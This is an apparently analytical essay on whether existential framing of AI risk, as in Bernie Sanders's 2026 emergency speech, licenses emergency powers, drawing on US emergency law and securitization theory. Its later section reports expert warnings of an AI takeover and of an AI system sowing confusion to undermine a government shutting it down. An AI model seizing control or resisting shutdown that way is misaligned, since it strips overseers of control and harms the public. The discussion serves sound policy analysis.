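# How Existential Framing of AI Risk Licenses Emergency Measures, and Whether They Recede

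## What an emergency power is, and what it means for one to recede

On 2 December 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, said on the Senate floor that artificial intelligence "is a national emergency" and asked Congress for immediate action. The speech changed no law, since under US statute only the president can declare a national emergency, and no vote followed, as Gioino noted in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). The bill Sanders wants Congress to pass, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. He plans to reintroduce it in January, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers meets.

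Governments have long kept special powers for wars, revolts, economic crises and epidemics. These powers let officials act faster than ordinary lawmaking allows, and sometimes in ways that ordinary law forbids. People accept them on the understanding that they will end when the danger does, but critics answer that they often stay. AI makes this dispute harder because someone who believes that humanity's survival is at stake has reason to accept measures they would refuse for almost any lesser danger. Unlike a war, a dangerous technology may also remain a threat for as long as people know how to build it.

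### Claim, acceptance and legal power

Talk of an AI emergency mixes up a claim that something threatens survival, an audience's acceptance of that claim, and a legal power to act on it. Sanders made the claim when he said that AI could escape human control and "threaten the very existence of humanity", as Giella reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). His speech also dealt with jobs, privacy, democracy and children's well-being. Sanders said he was not an expert and relied on people who are. His prepared remarks cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, on the risk of extinction, according to Curi's *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (2026). He acknowledged that the experts' fears might prove misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". His argument rests on the possibility of a very large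 loss and does not depend on a forecast that the loss will happen.

Acceptance is harder to judge. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. But agreeing that a risk exists is a much smaller step than agreeing to a ban, and this result doesn't measure support for a ban. Sanders also has to persuade a far narrower audience than the public. He needs majorities in both chambers and a president willing to sign, or two-thirds of each chamber if the president refuses.

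Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, statutory powers reserved for a national emergency take effect only when the president specifically declares one. The president must then immediately send the declaration to Congress and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

Acceptance and legal power can also exist without each other. In 1861, Abraham Lincoln had broad acceptance but doubtful legal power. That April, with Congress out of session and southern states seceding, he ordered a blockade of southern ports. In May he enlarged the regular army by 22,714 men, although the Constitution gives Congress the job of raising armies. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019) recounts that he told Congress in July he had acted, "whether strictly legal or not", on what looked like popular demand and public necessity. Congress later approved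 the larger army.

In 2019, President Trump declared a national emergency at the southern border after Congress refused to fund a wall there. Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained* treats the declaration as an abuse. According to the Cato Institute, the House voted 248 to 181 and the Senate 53 to 36 to end the emergency. Both majorities fell short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so the declaration stood.

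US law does not require a threat to survival before a president declares a national emergency. The National Emergencies Act does not define "national emergency", and the Congressional Research Service's *Definition of National Emergency under the National Emergencies Act* describes how courts might handle that. Judges might leave the question to elected politicians, or conclude that the Act leaves the definition to the president. They might also rule on a particular action under an emergency statute without deciding whether an emergency exists. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the usual basis for US sanctions, is more specific. According to the U.S. Code, it applies only to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, with its source wholly or substantially outside the United States. A president could invoke that law over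 AI without mentioning extinction, but would have to point to a foreign source. Existential framing therefore matters mainly in politics, where it can win acceptance for a measure that Congress or the public would otherwise refuse.

### What makes a power an emergency power

An emergency power is legal authority available only in declared or defined exceptional circumstances, with fewer checks than usual. In an early American example, Congress authorized the president in 1792 to call out the militia against insurrections, provided that he first issued a proclamation warning the insurgents to stop. Resistance to a federal whiskey tax had by then begun in western Pennsylvania and elsewhere. George Washington issued the proclamation in August 1794, and when the revolt continued, he took command of the forces that put it down. Congress still writes such powers in advance, and the president activates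 them with a public statement.

The constitutions of many other countries let a head of state who declares an emergency suspend some or all constitutional rights, whereas the American president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress, as Goitein explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025). Congress can in principle take these powers back, but the 2019 votes showed that it needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers if the president wants to keep them.

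The Congressional Research Service identifies four aspects of an emergency. It is sudden and of unknown duration. It endangers life and well-being. Someone has to perceive it as an emergency, and the Constitution does not always settle who. Finally, it demands an immediate response that existing rules cannot supply. The constitutional scholar Edward Corwin made this last point when he wrote that emergency conditions lack "enough of stability or recurrency" for a government to handle them by rule. Floods and storms can kill many people, but the Service leaves them out of its account because they recur and standing federal programs already deal with them.

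### Existential risk, and why it fits the idea of emergency badly

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 paper *Existential Risks* contrasted such risks with disasters that humanity could survive and recover from. By his definition, a world war fought with conventional weapons would be recoverable, and so would a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, though he added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. As an example of an existential risk, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives a nuclear winter that leads to a prolonged collapse of agriculture.

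The definition covers more than extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, in which people live on but lose meaningful influence over their future and any means of regaining it. The paper separates all three from recoverable catastrophes, because an argument can otherwise slide unnoticed from "AI may cause serious harm" to "AI may eliminate humanity." This can happen in political speech. Sanders cited the November 2026 outages in banking, air travel and email as a possible beginning of wider breakdowns, then went on to the end of humanity. The country recovered from the outages, and the administration denied that they were major coordinated cyberattacks. Even if AI had caused them, they would be weak evidence about extinction, and a power that makes sense against failing infrastructure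 might be useless or excessive against a loss of human control.

Of the four aspects of an emergency, existential risk from AI easily satisfies gravity, but its timing is a problem. Researchers have warned about the danger for years, so it is hardly unforeseen, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that permanent disempowerment need not begin with an acute disaster. If the emergency has no clear start, it may have no clear end either.

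This can lead to opposite conclusions. Corwin's test suggests that a danger lasting decades belongs under ordinary, permanent law, as floods do. The alternative view is that the emergency is the present period, while the technology is advancing and the rules do not yet exist. Sanders's bill has elements of both. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) and a pause on advanced AI that lasts until a federal regulator has set safety rules.

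### Sunset clauses and ratchets

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless it is renewed. The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970, for example, let the president impose certain wage and price controls and expired automatically in 1974. Under a sunset clause, a power's supporters must win a majority to keep it. Otherwise, its opponents would need a majority to end it, and in the United States often one large enough to override a veto.

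The ratchet effect is the tendency of powers to grow in a crisis and not return fully to their earlier level, even if some of the crisis controls end. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could prioritize and regulate the manufacture of military material. The fighting stopped in 1953, but in 2019 the Congressional Research Service still gave the Act as an example of the emergency laws that Congress keeps ready for the president's use.

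### Four ways a power can finish

Someone can decide to end an emergency power. In February 1917 President Woodrow Wilson issued a proclamation on shipping, the first to declare a national emergency in the modern form. Congress ended it by statute on 3 March 1921, along with other wartime measures.

The power can lapse, as the wage and price controls did in 1974. A lapse needs no vote because the authority ends on a set date.

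One emergency power can replace another. For decades, presidents used a wartime trade law of 1917, the Trading with the Enemy Act, to act in peacetime emergencies. In 1977 Congress confined that law to wartime, and in the same statute enacted the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gave the president new economic powers for peacetime emergencies. The change mattered because the new law had limits that the old one lacked, but a president who wanted to block a foreign government's assets in 1978 could still do so by declaring an emergency.

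Finally, the power can become ordinary law, which is called normalization. After a terrorist attack, for example, a parliament might give the police a new search power for two years, then write the same power into the permanent criminal code as the two years run out. The emergency law would expire on schedule, but the police would keep the power and no longer need an emergency to use it.

A power has receded only if it ends by decision or by lapse. If it is replaced or normalized, the government keeps the substance of the power, whatever happens to the original law. A researcher who records the two-year police law as "expired" will therefore count it as a success, even though the police can still stop people in the street as they did before.

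A power that has been normalized has not receded, but "receded" describes only whether a power ended, and some powers ought to continue. A permanent statute usually gets a fuller debate than a crisis measure, courts can review it in the normal way, and a lasting rule may be the honest response to a danger that has turned out to be lasting. The problem arises when a government wins consent for a measure by promising that it is temporary and the measure then becomes permanent, because people consented only to a temporary one.

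A power with a sunset clause has not lapsed if the legislature keeps extending it. Even when a power does end, much of what it did can remain in place. In 1976, when Congress put a two-year limit on powers based on previously declared emergencies, it preserved pending proceedings and penalties already incurred.

### Powers on the books that nobody is using

A power can also sit unused, in which case it has neither receded nor remained in use. Most American emergency statutes are standby laws, dormant until a president makes a declaration. When a president ends the declaration, the declaration has receded but the statute remains, and the next declaration can reactivate it without a new vote in Congress.

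A Senate committee counted about 470 emergency provisions in 1973, the vast majority of them dormant. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, counted 123 standby powers in 2019, according to the Cato Institute, and Protect Democracy, drawing on the Brennan Center, reports that a declaration makes more than 130 available. The Senate committee and the Brennan Center compiled their lists separately, so the gap between the totals is not a reliable measure of how many powers Congress has repealed, though the National Emergencies Act did eliminate some. The 1973 count does show that single powers can recede while the total grows, since standby laws kept accumulating in the half century after Wilson's shipping emergency ended in 1921.

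A dormant power is less intrusive than an active one, and a government may have good reason to prepare for a crisis. But a future president can still use that power for purposes its drafters never considered, as happened with the military construction law invoked in the 2019 border emergency.

The dispute over AI and emergency powers depends on three questions: when a claim of possible catastrophe justifies extraordinary controls, how often powers granted on such grounds end, and which legal designs help them end. The answer to the first depends on the other two. A senator asking for an emergency power is asking people to accept its burdens for a few years if such powers usually recede, but for a permanent change in what the government may do if they usually don't. In the second case, "rather be safe than sorry" has to account for the danger from the power as well as the danger from AI.

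## How calling something a threat to survival makes exceptional measures acceptable

Sanders was trying to win consent for unusual measures by presenting a problem as a threat to survival. International relations scholars have studied such attempts since the end of the Cold War. Their main account of how these attempts work is securitization theory, which came from researchers in Copenhagen and was set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Securitization is the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as a threat to survival that warrants exceptional measures.

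The book grew out of a dispute about what the word "security" should cover. As the Soviet threat faded, many scholars wanted it to include poverty, migration and the environment as well as armies. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, describe Wæver's objection that such a wide definition would keep growing until it covered all of politics. He asked instead what turns a problem into a security problem. The number of deaths can't be the whole answer. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments have fought wars and restricted civil rights over terrorism while accepting road deaths as normal.

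### From the claim to the measure

The speaker is usually a minister or another member of an elite, but can also be a lobbyist or pressure group. The speaker first names a referent object, the thing said to be threatened, which must have what the 1998 book calls "a legitimate claim to survival". This is often a state, but it may be a religious community, an industry or a single species. The speaker then presents something as a threat to that object's existence, and argues that the danger is urgent and ordinary procedures would be too slow.

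So far this is only a securitizing move. It succeeds if the audience, meaning those whose acceptance the speaker needs, agrees that the threat exists and that the proposed response is necessary. The government can then take actions that the normal rules would forbid or delay, such as using force, acting in secret or suspending rights.

A threat is existential in the Copenhagen sense if it would end the referent object, whatever that is. This meaning is looser than Bostrom's definition of existential risk. A politician who warns that imports will wipe out the national steel industry is making an existential claim, although nobody would die. An official who warns that a rival's lead in AI could end a country's independence is also making one.

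Ordinary politics involves trade-offs between goals. A government weighs a new hospital against a tax cut, and the losing side can try again next year. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde argue that a threat to survival can't be weighed this way, because if the threatened thing (the "referent object") perishes, the other goals will no longer matter. Anyone who accepts this premise has a reason to put the threat first, and objections about cost or procedure seem minor by comparison.

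Calling something a threat to survival is an argument for giving it priority, and it does not show that any particular measure would work. But a government that persuades people the threat is real often gets wide freedom to choose the response too. Baele and Thomson quote Thierry Balzacq and Stefano Guzzini's observation that successful securitization lets policymakers adopt "whatever means they deem appropriate".

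### Why Wæver treated "security" as an act

Wæver borrowed the idea that words can change a situation from the philosopher J. L. Austin, whose 1955 lectures became the book *How to Do Things with Words*. Austin studied sentences that perform an action. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding gets married by saying it, and someone who leaves a watch to a brother in a will makes the gift by writing the sentence. E-International Relations quotes the 1998 book's list of examples, which includes betting, making a promise and naming a ship. It would be odd to ask whether such a sentence is true, rather than whether it succeeded in performing the action.

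Austin distinguished between what a speaker says, what the speaker does in saying it and what effects follow. If a president says "this virus threatens the nation", the words describe a virus. By saying them, the president warns of a danger and, on Wæver's view, claims a special right to act against it. The effects might include fear, obedience or ridicule. Wæver also called such a statement "a kind of promise", since a leader who declares a threat to survival undertakes to deal with it.

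A securitizing move, which presents something as a threat to survival, is more likely to succeed under certain conditions. According to the 1998 book, the claim should include a threat to existence, a point of no return and a possible way out. The speaker also needs enough standing for the audience to listen. Sanders lacked this standing himself and drew on that of Hinton and Bengio by citing them. It also helps if the danger resembles things that people already fear, such as tanks massing at a border. None of these conditions guarantees success, and many moves fail.

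### One case from start to finish

In March 2020 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the country that it was "at war" with the new coronavirus. Baele and Thomson treat the pandemic as a textbook case of securitization, and the steps are easy to see in his speech. Macron spoke with the authority of a head of state. The referent objects were the country's citizens and what he called "the Nation's cohesion". He admitted that such decisions had no precedent in peacetime, and said that security required them. Speakers who ask for exceptional measures usually have to make both points, because they must justify departing from normal rules and can do so by citing a threat to survival.

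Talk of war helped make the measures acceptable, because people expect to give up liberties and follow orders in wartime. Boris Johnson also compared Britain's pandemic measures to those of the Second World War, and King Abdullah II of Jordan put on a military uniform and told Jordanians that each of them was a soldier.

Macron was addressing both the public and Parliament. The public mostly complied with the lockdown that began the next day, though some people may have stayed at home to avoid a fine rather than because he had persuaded them. Parliament gave its consent six days into the lockdown, in a law of 23 March that created a "state of health emergency" and let the prime minister restrict movement by decree. In the United States, Donald Trump used the existing Defense Production Act to direct the supply of medical equipment, so he needed no new vote.

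Critics in many countries called for more parliamentary scrutiny or more proportionate measures. Sweden's government faced the same virus but largely avoided the language of war and appealed to individual responsibility. Securitization theory does not deny that the virus would have killed people whatever leaders called it, but the contrast with Sweden suggests that the danger alone did not determine how far governments would go.

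### What later scholars changed

The French case raises the question of how to tell whether an audience has agreed, which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde left vague. They required only that the argument gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, object that nobody has said how to detect resonance. One proposal was to look for a change in policy, but it is unclear how large the change should be to count.

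Balzacq had earlier challenged the idea that the word "security" has the same force wherever a powerful person uses it. He described securitization as an exchange in a particular setting, which depends on who is speaking, what the audience already believes and how much power each side has. This explains why the same warning can persuade people in one country and sound absurd in another, or persuade people after an attack who had dismissed it a year earlier.

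He and his co-authors also stress that a speaker may face several audiences and needs to win over the one that can authorize action, which they call the enabling audience. They cite Paul Roe's study of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair did not persuade the public, but Parliament formally agreed and the invasion went ahead. Sanders is in roughly the opposite position, with more support among the public than in Congress.

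Adam Côté reviewed a body of empirical studies in 2016 and concluded that audiences question and bargain with the speaker over repeated encounters, rather than just saying yes or no, and can change the outcome. His account corrects the picture of a leader making one decisive speech to a passive public.

Didier Bigo and others, often known as the Paris School, doubt that issues become security matters mainly through speeches. They study how police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts can turn an issue into a security matter through their daily routines. When these officials share databases and methods, they begin to handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as parts of one problem, and nobody has to persuade the public that a migrant threatens the nation. Tugba Basaran found that even measures that look exceptional, such as holding arriving foreigners in special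 airport zones, can rest on ordinary laws. A researcher who looked only for dramatic declarations would miss all of this, and a reformer could not end such measures by revoking a declaration, because there is none.

On the 1998 account, a securitizing move succeeds when the audience accepts that the threat justifies breaking the normal rules. Rita Floyd argued in 2016 that it succeeds when the speaker, or someone acting on the speaker's instructions, changes course and justifies the change by pointing to the threat. The measure need not be extraordinary. A government that warns of terrorism and then hires more police through the regular budget has securitized terrorism on Floyd's test, though it has gained no emergency power. Her test fits what democratic governments usually do, but it makes securitization much more common and less alarming than the Copenhagen School thought.

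The way researchers choose cases and speeches weakens the evidence for all these versions. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka note that researchers have mostly studied cases in which securitization succeeded, and Baele and Thomson add that few explain how they chose the speeches they analyzed. The studies are therefore much better evidence of how a claim that survival is at stake can win consent than of how often it does.

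### Threat logic and risk logic

The 1998 account fits an enemy army better than a danger that may take decades to arrive or never arrive. Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) used climate change to describe a different way of arguing. Speakers who use threat logic say that something is about to destroy the referent object, while those who use risk logic say that conditions exist that could lead to harm and ask for steps to manage them. The table follows a scheme by Mark Rhinard and colleagues. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted that scheme in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to sort American texts about AI, and found both logics in them.

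| | Threat logic | Risk logic | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | A direct harm endangers the referent object's existence | Certain conditions could lead to harm | The issue is measurable and open to adjustment |
| Political imperative | Defend the object against an outside threat | Improve governance and make the object more resilient | Gain the most benefit through trade-offs with other goods |
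| Effects | Justifies exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Justifies precautions, including safety margins | Justifies trade-offs |

Dutch flood policy is an example of risk logic built into a state's institutions. After the rivers flooded in 1993 and 1995, the Netherlands set up a second Delta committee, successor to the one behind its sea defenses. This led to a special law, a commissioner, and a fund of about 1.25 billion euros a year until 2032. *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (2023) analyzed 19 policy documents and seven interviews and found risk language about water but little about heat or drought, which the country has no similar history of fighting. *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2023) compared Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands and found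 risk-oriented securitization that officials presented as "business as usual".

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, the Copenhagen School's 1998 book, observes that a Dutch official who says "dikes" has already claimed urgency and priority, because earlier generations settled the argument over whether flood defenses deserve them. This is one way a danger can keep its special status long after anyone has had to justify it.

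Risk logic usually supports milder measures than threat logic, but they may last longer because the probability of a danger such as flooding never falls to zero, whereas an army can be beaten. Thomas Diez and co-authors described the result as "a less extreme but permanent or indefinite state of emergency". Corry discusses a similar worry among writers on risk, that governments will make exceptional measures permanent and aim them at hypothetical dangers.

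Corry treats "riskification" as a speech act separate from securitization, while Diez and co-authors see risk and threat as milder and stronger forms of securitization. According to IBEI's summary of *The Securitisation of Climate Change*, their comparison of Germany, Mexico, Turkey and the United States also sorted climate claims by whether the thing in danger was a territory, individual people or the planet. If Corry is right, a permanent safety rule is simply regulation, but if Diez and co-authors are right, it may deserve some of the suspicion people direct at emergency powers.

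Many warnings about AI combine threat logic, because the loss would be final, with risk logic, because nobody can say when or whether it will come. The combination can justify strong measures with no obvious point at which to stop them.

### When the thing threatened is humanity

Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the thing threatened is larger than a state, such as humanity. Buzan and Wæver developed the idea in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). Until then, the Copenhagen School had concentrated on states and similar groups, partly because such groups easily see each other as threats and because it is hard to find an audience for a claim about everyone. The 2009 article examined the level between these groups and humanity as a whole, where one large claim can organize many smaller ones. For example, governments on each side of the Cold War could present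 local conflicts as parts of a single struggle. *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a study of security speech in China, adds the campaign against nuclear weapons and climate change as examples.

No world government exists to accept claims that humanity is in danger and act on them. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, started from this problem in the dissertation he completed shortly before his death in 2023. He asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against threats to all of humanity. According to the abstract, included in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the great powers decide in the absence of a world authority, and they act together only when they see the danger as one to humanity. When each sees it as a danger to its own nation, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the common threat.

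The first of Sears's three case studies is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946. Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946 as "a choice between the quick and the dead". The United States proposed to give up its bombs only once controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban first. Both went on to build large arsenals. Baruch's speech presented humanity as what had to be protected, but national security determined the policy.

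The Biological Weapons Convention, which Sears followed from 1968 to 1972, did ban an entire class of weapons, but it had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons program after signing it. Sears's remaining case, AI from 2014 onward, was still unfolding when he wrote.

He also looked more briefly at other attempts, including those on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation, global warming and the loss of biodiversity. The ozone hole is among the partial successes. It was also an easier problem than the bomb, because industry could find substitutes for the chemicals governments had to phase out, and no great power expected that giving them up would leave it vulnerable in a war.

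Sears traced the choice between national and human security to the stability of the balance of power, the influence of domestic groups and the beliefs of leaders. These factors are plausible, but with so few cases it is hard to tell whether talk of national security causes rivalry or follows from it. Since the balance of power is one of these factors, some of the rivalry seems to come first.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) explain the failures differently in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. They examined the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992, and argue that policymakers in a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" such threats, treating them as something humanity can live with indefinitely. They reason that accepting that humanity's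 time might run out would call the system of states into question.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) puts more weight on timing. According to the summary *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, leaders disagreed about whether the atomic bomb was an existential threat when it was new. Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time the danger was widely recognized, governments had built their defenses around the weapon and would have found it hard to give up. Each generation also gets most of the benefit of deterrence and passes much of the risk to the next.

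Some critics worry less about the failures than about what success might bring. In *Existential security*, a response to Sears's earlier work, Hobson and Corry (2023) asked whether a policy of safeguarding humanity would end up globalizing power. In practice, someone who speaks for humanity usually has to ask a national government to act, so any exceptional authority goes to that government. People in other countries may be part of the referent object (those to be protected) without being part of the audience.

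### Taking an issue out of the emergency

Desecuritization is the return of an issue from exceptional treatment to ordinary politics. Wæver considered it the better outcome in most cases, and the 1998 book calls it the "optimal long range option". He argued that securitization weakens democracy by leaving less room for dissent, and that it feeds conflict because one side's defensive measures look to the other like preparations for attack.

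Desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary politics, doesn't always end the emergency powers that the issue was used to justify, because those powers can become normalized. An emergency law can also lapse on its set date while the public is still frightened.

Critics, usually citing climate change, reply that some real threats have received too little attention and that treating them as emergencies would be an improvement. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, summarizes the opposing fears, including a stronger executive, suspended rights and state violence. Oels (2012) found no evidence that governments had taken such measures over climate change, despite years of alarming speeches. Her finding weakens the claim that existential language leads automatically to emergency rule. The critics have little reason for hope either, because the same speeches had not brought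 the drastic emissions cuts they wanted.

Nuclear war is a harder example for Wæver's side, because ordinary politics has left this possible catastrophe largely unaddressed for decades. Surveys during and since the Cold War suggest that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and colleagues found in 1986 that people saw it as a worry for the distant future and as something they could do nothing about. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) adds that the routines of deterrence give states a sense of stability, even though they keep the danger in place.

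Wæver's preference allows for such cases, since he held it only other things being equal. But securitization theory cannot identify them, because it explains how people come to believe in a threat, not whether they are right. Floyd has tried to fill this gap with a theory of "just securitization", which sets out when securitizing an issue is morally right.

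## Who describes AI as a threat to survival, and who accepts it

For years, the claim that AI could end humanity came mainly from a small circle of philosophers and computer scientists. In May 2023, hundreds of better-known people endorsed it by signing the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a preamble, the organizers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the gravest risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously.

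Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build the systems in question. Other signatories include US Representative Ted Lieu, scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence, and the climate scientist Alan Robock, known for his work on nuclear winter.

The sentence identifies a referent object, humanity, and a threat to it, but no particular measure. People who wanted a worldwide ban and people who wanted a bigger research budget could both sign it, so the signatures show agreement about the danger but very little about which remedies the signatories supported. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, came closer to a demand in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, where he called for the same level of effort that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

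Officials soon repeated the claim. On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the whole sentence to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023). She added that AI was moving faster than its own developers had expected and that Europe had "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. Her language was urgent, but her proposals were ordinary. She asked Parliament to finish the AI Act, proposed an international scientific panel like the one on climate change, and opened Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups. If opening the supercomputers affected the pace of AI development at all, it would speed it up.

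The extinction statement cannot have prompted the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years earlier, in 2021. Floyd's test requires a speaker to change course and cite the threat as the reason, and only the scientific panel might count as such a change. Von der Leyen accepted the claim in words but asked for no exceptional power.

### From a global priority to a slowdown

By 2026, people who described AI as a threat to survival were asking for more. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research itself, and that capabilities could then run "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because no company or country wants to slow down alone while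 its rivals carry on, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing development.

The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, but many news reports turned this into a request to slow down now. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a story from CNN's wire service, is an example. The difference matters for emergency powers because a government can pay for research on how to verify a slowdown out of its regular budget, but imposing one on private companies would require an authority that few governments have. Some signatories did want the slowdown itself. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms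 voluntarily, before the government got involved.

On 12 September Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

Two months later Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto that Hinton hosts. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI, later worked at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, which he called his most important sentence. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as saying that in a takeover, AI systems with their own goals "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would have as little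 success as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition also covers a takeover that leaves everyone alive and disempowered.

A few days later, speaking as a private citizen in an interview, he put the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The signatories of 2023 had given no date. A date supplies the point of no return that the Copenhagen School thought a persuasive claim should have, and it makes delay look dangerous. It also makes the claim only slightly easier to check, because someone who puts the risk at 10 percent should expect a year without a takeover.

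Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano also worries that if a government took dramatic action to shut AI down, an AI system could sow confusion about what was happening. Ordinary people would not know whether the problem came from AI or from "a government abusing AI". Public acceptance could then collapse just when officials needed it. The same confusion would also help a government that wanted to misuse its emergency powers, since outsiders could not easily check its account.

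### The rival claim: an adversary wins

Other speakers say the threat is a foreign rival getting powerful AI first. The best-known version is *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who went on to found an AI investment firm. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read it as an argument for protecting the "free world", represented by the United States, from rivals such as China. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to speed up work on AI as capable as people.

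President Trump took this side when reporters asked him about Amodei's proposal on 13 September 2026. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said some regulation might be needed, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen". He also argued that winning would help with the risks.

The two claims have the same form but call for opposite measures. People who fear for humanity want developers to slow down, and they need China as a partner because a slowdown that leaves out a major country won't hold. Those who fear for the nation see China as the danger and want American developers to speed up. Each remedy makes the other danger worse, since a slowdown by the United States alone might hand China the lead, and a race gives both countries reason to take less care. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells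 mention an extreme case in which a country about to fall behind permanently attacks its rival's data centers first.

In practice people combine arguments about China with arguments about losing control of AI. Christiano wants the labs to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This is partly because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence halfway through its development, and American labs would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to get safety right.

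Some measures protect both a nation and humanity. Ordering companies to guard their model weights against Chinese spies also keeps the weights from terrorists, and requiring safeguards against AI-designed pathogens protects other countries too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare this with the United States ending its biological weapons program for its own security, which also made the world safer. They conclude that how a speaker describes the threat and which measures follow matter more than whether the aim is to protect a nation or humanity.

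### What 25 American texts contain

The study by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, the source of the earlier comparison of threat logic and risk logic, is the most detailed look so far at who makes which claim. They chose 25 "speech acts" from US government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" or "adversary", taking the first codes from securitization theory and adding others after a first reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and how often codes appeared together.

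"Security" was the most frequent of the codes they list, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135, "control" with 659, "militarization" with 575 and "regulation" with 457. "Protection" (388) and "threat" (383) came next, ahead of "impact" (293) and "adversary" (255). The pairings are more informative than the totals:

| Passages also coded as | Risk | Threat | Catastrophic | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
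| Security | 145 | 90 | 29 | 25 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |

Writers who used the language of catastrophe discussed control and regulation but never militarization. Those who discussed an adversary paired it with militarization 18 times and with regulation once. These counts are small, but they are consistent with two separate conversations.

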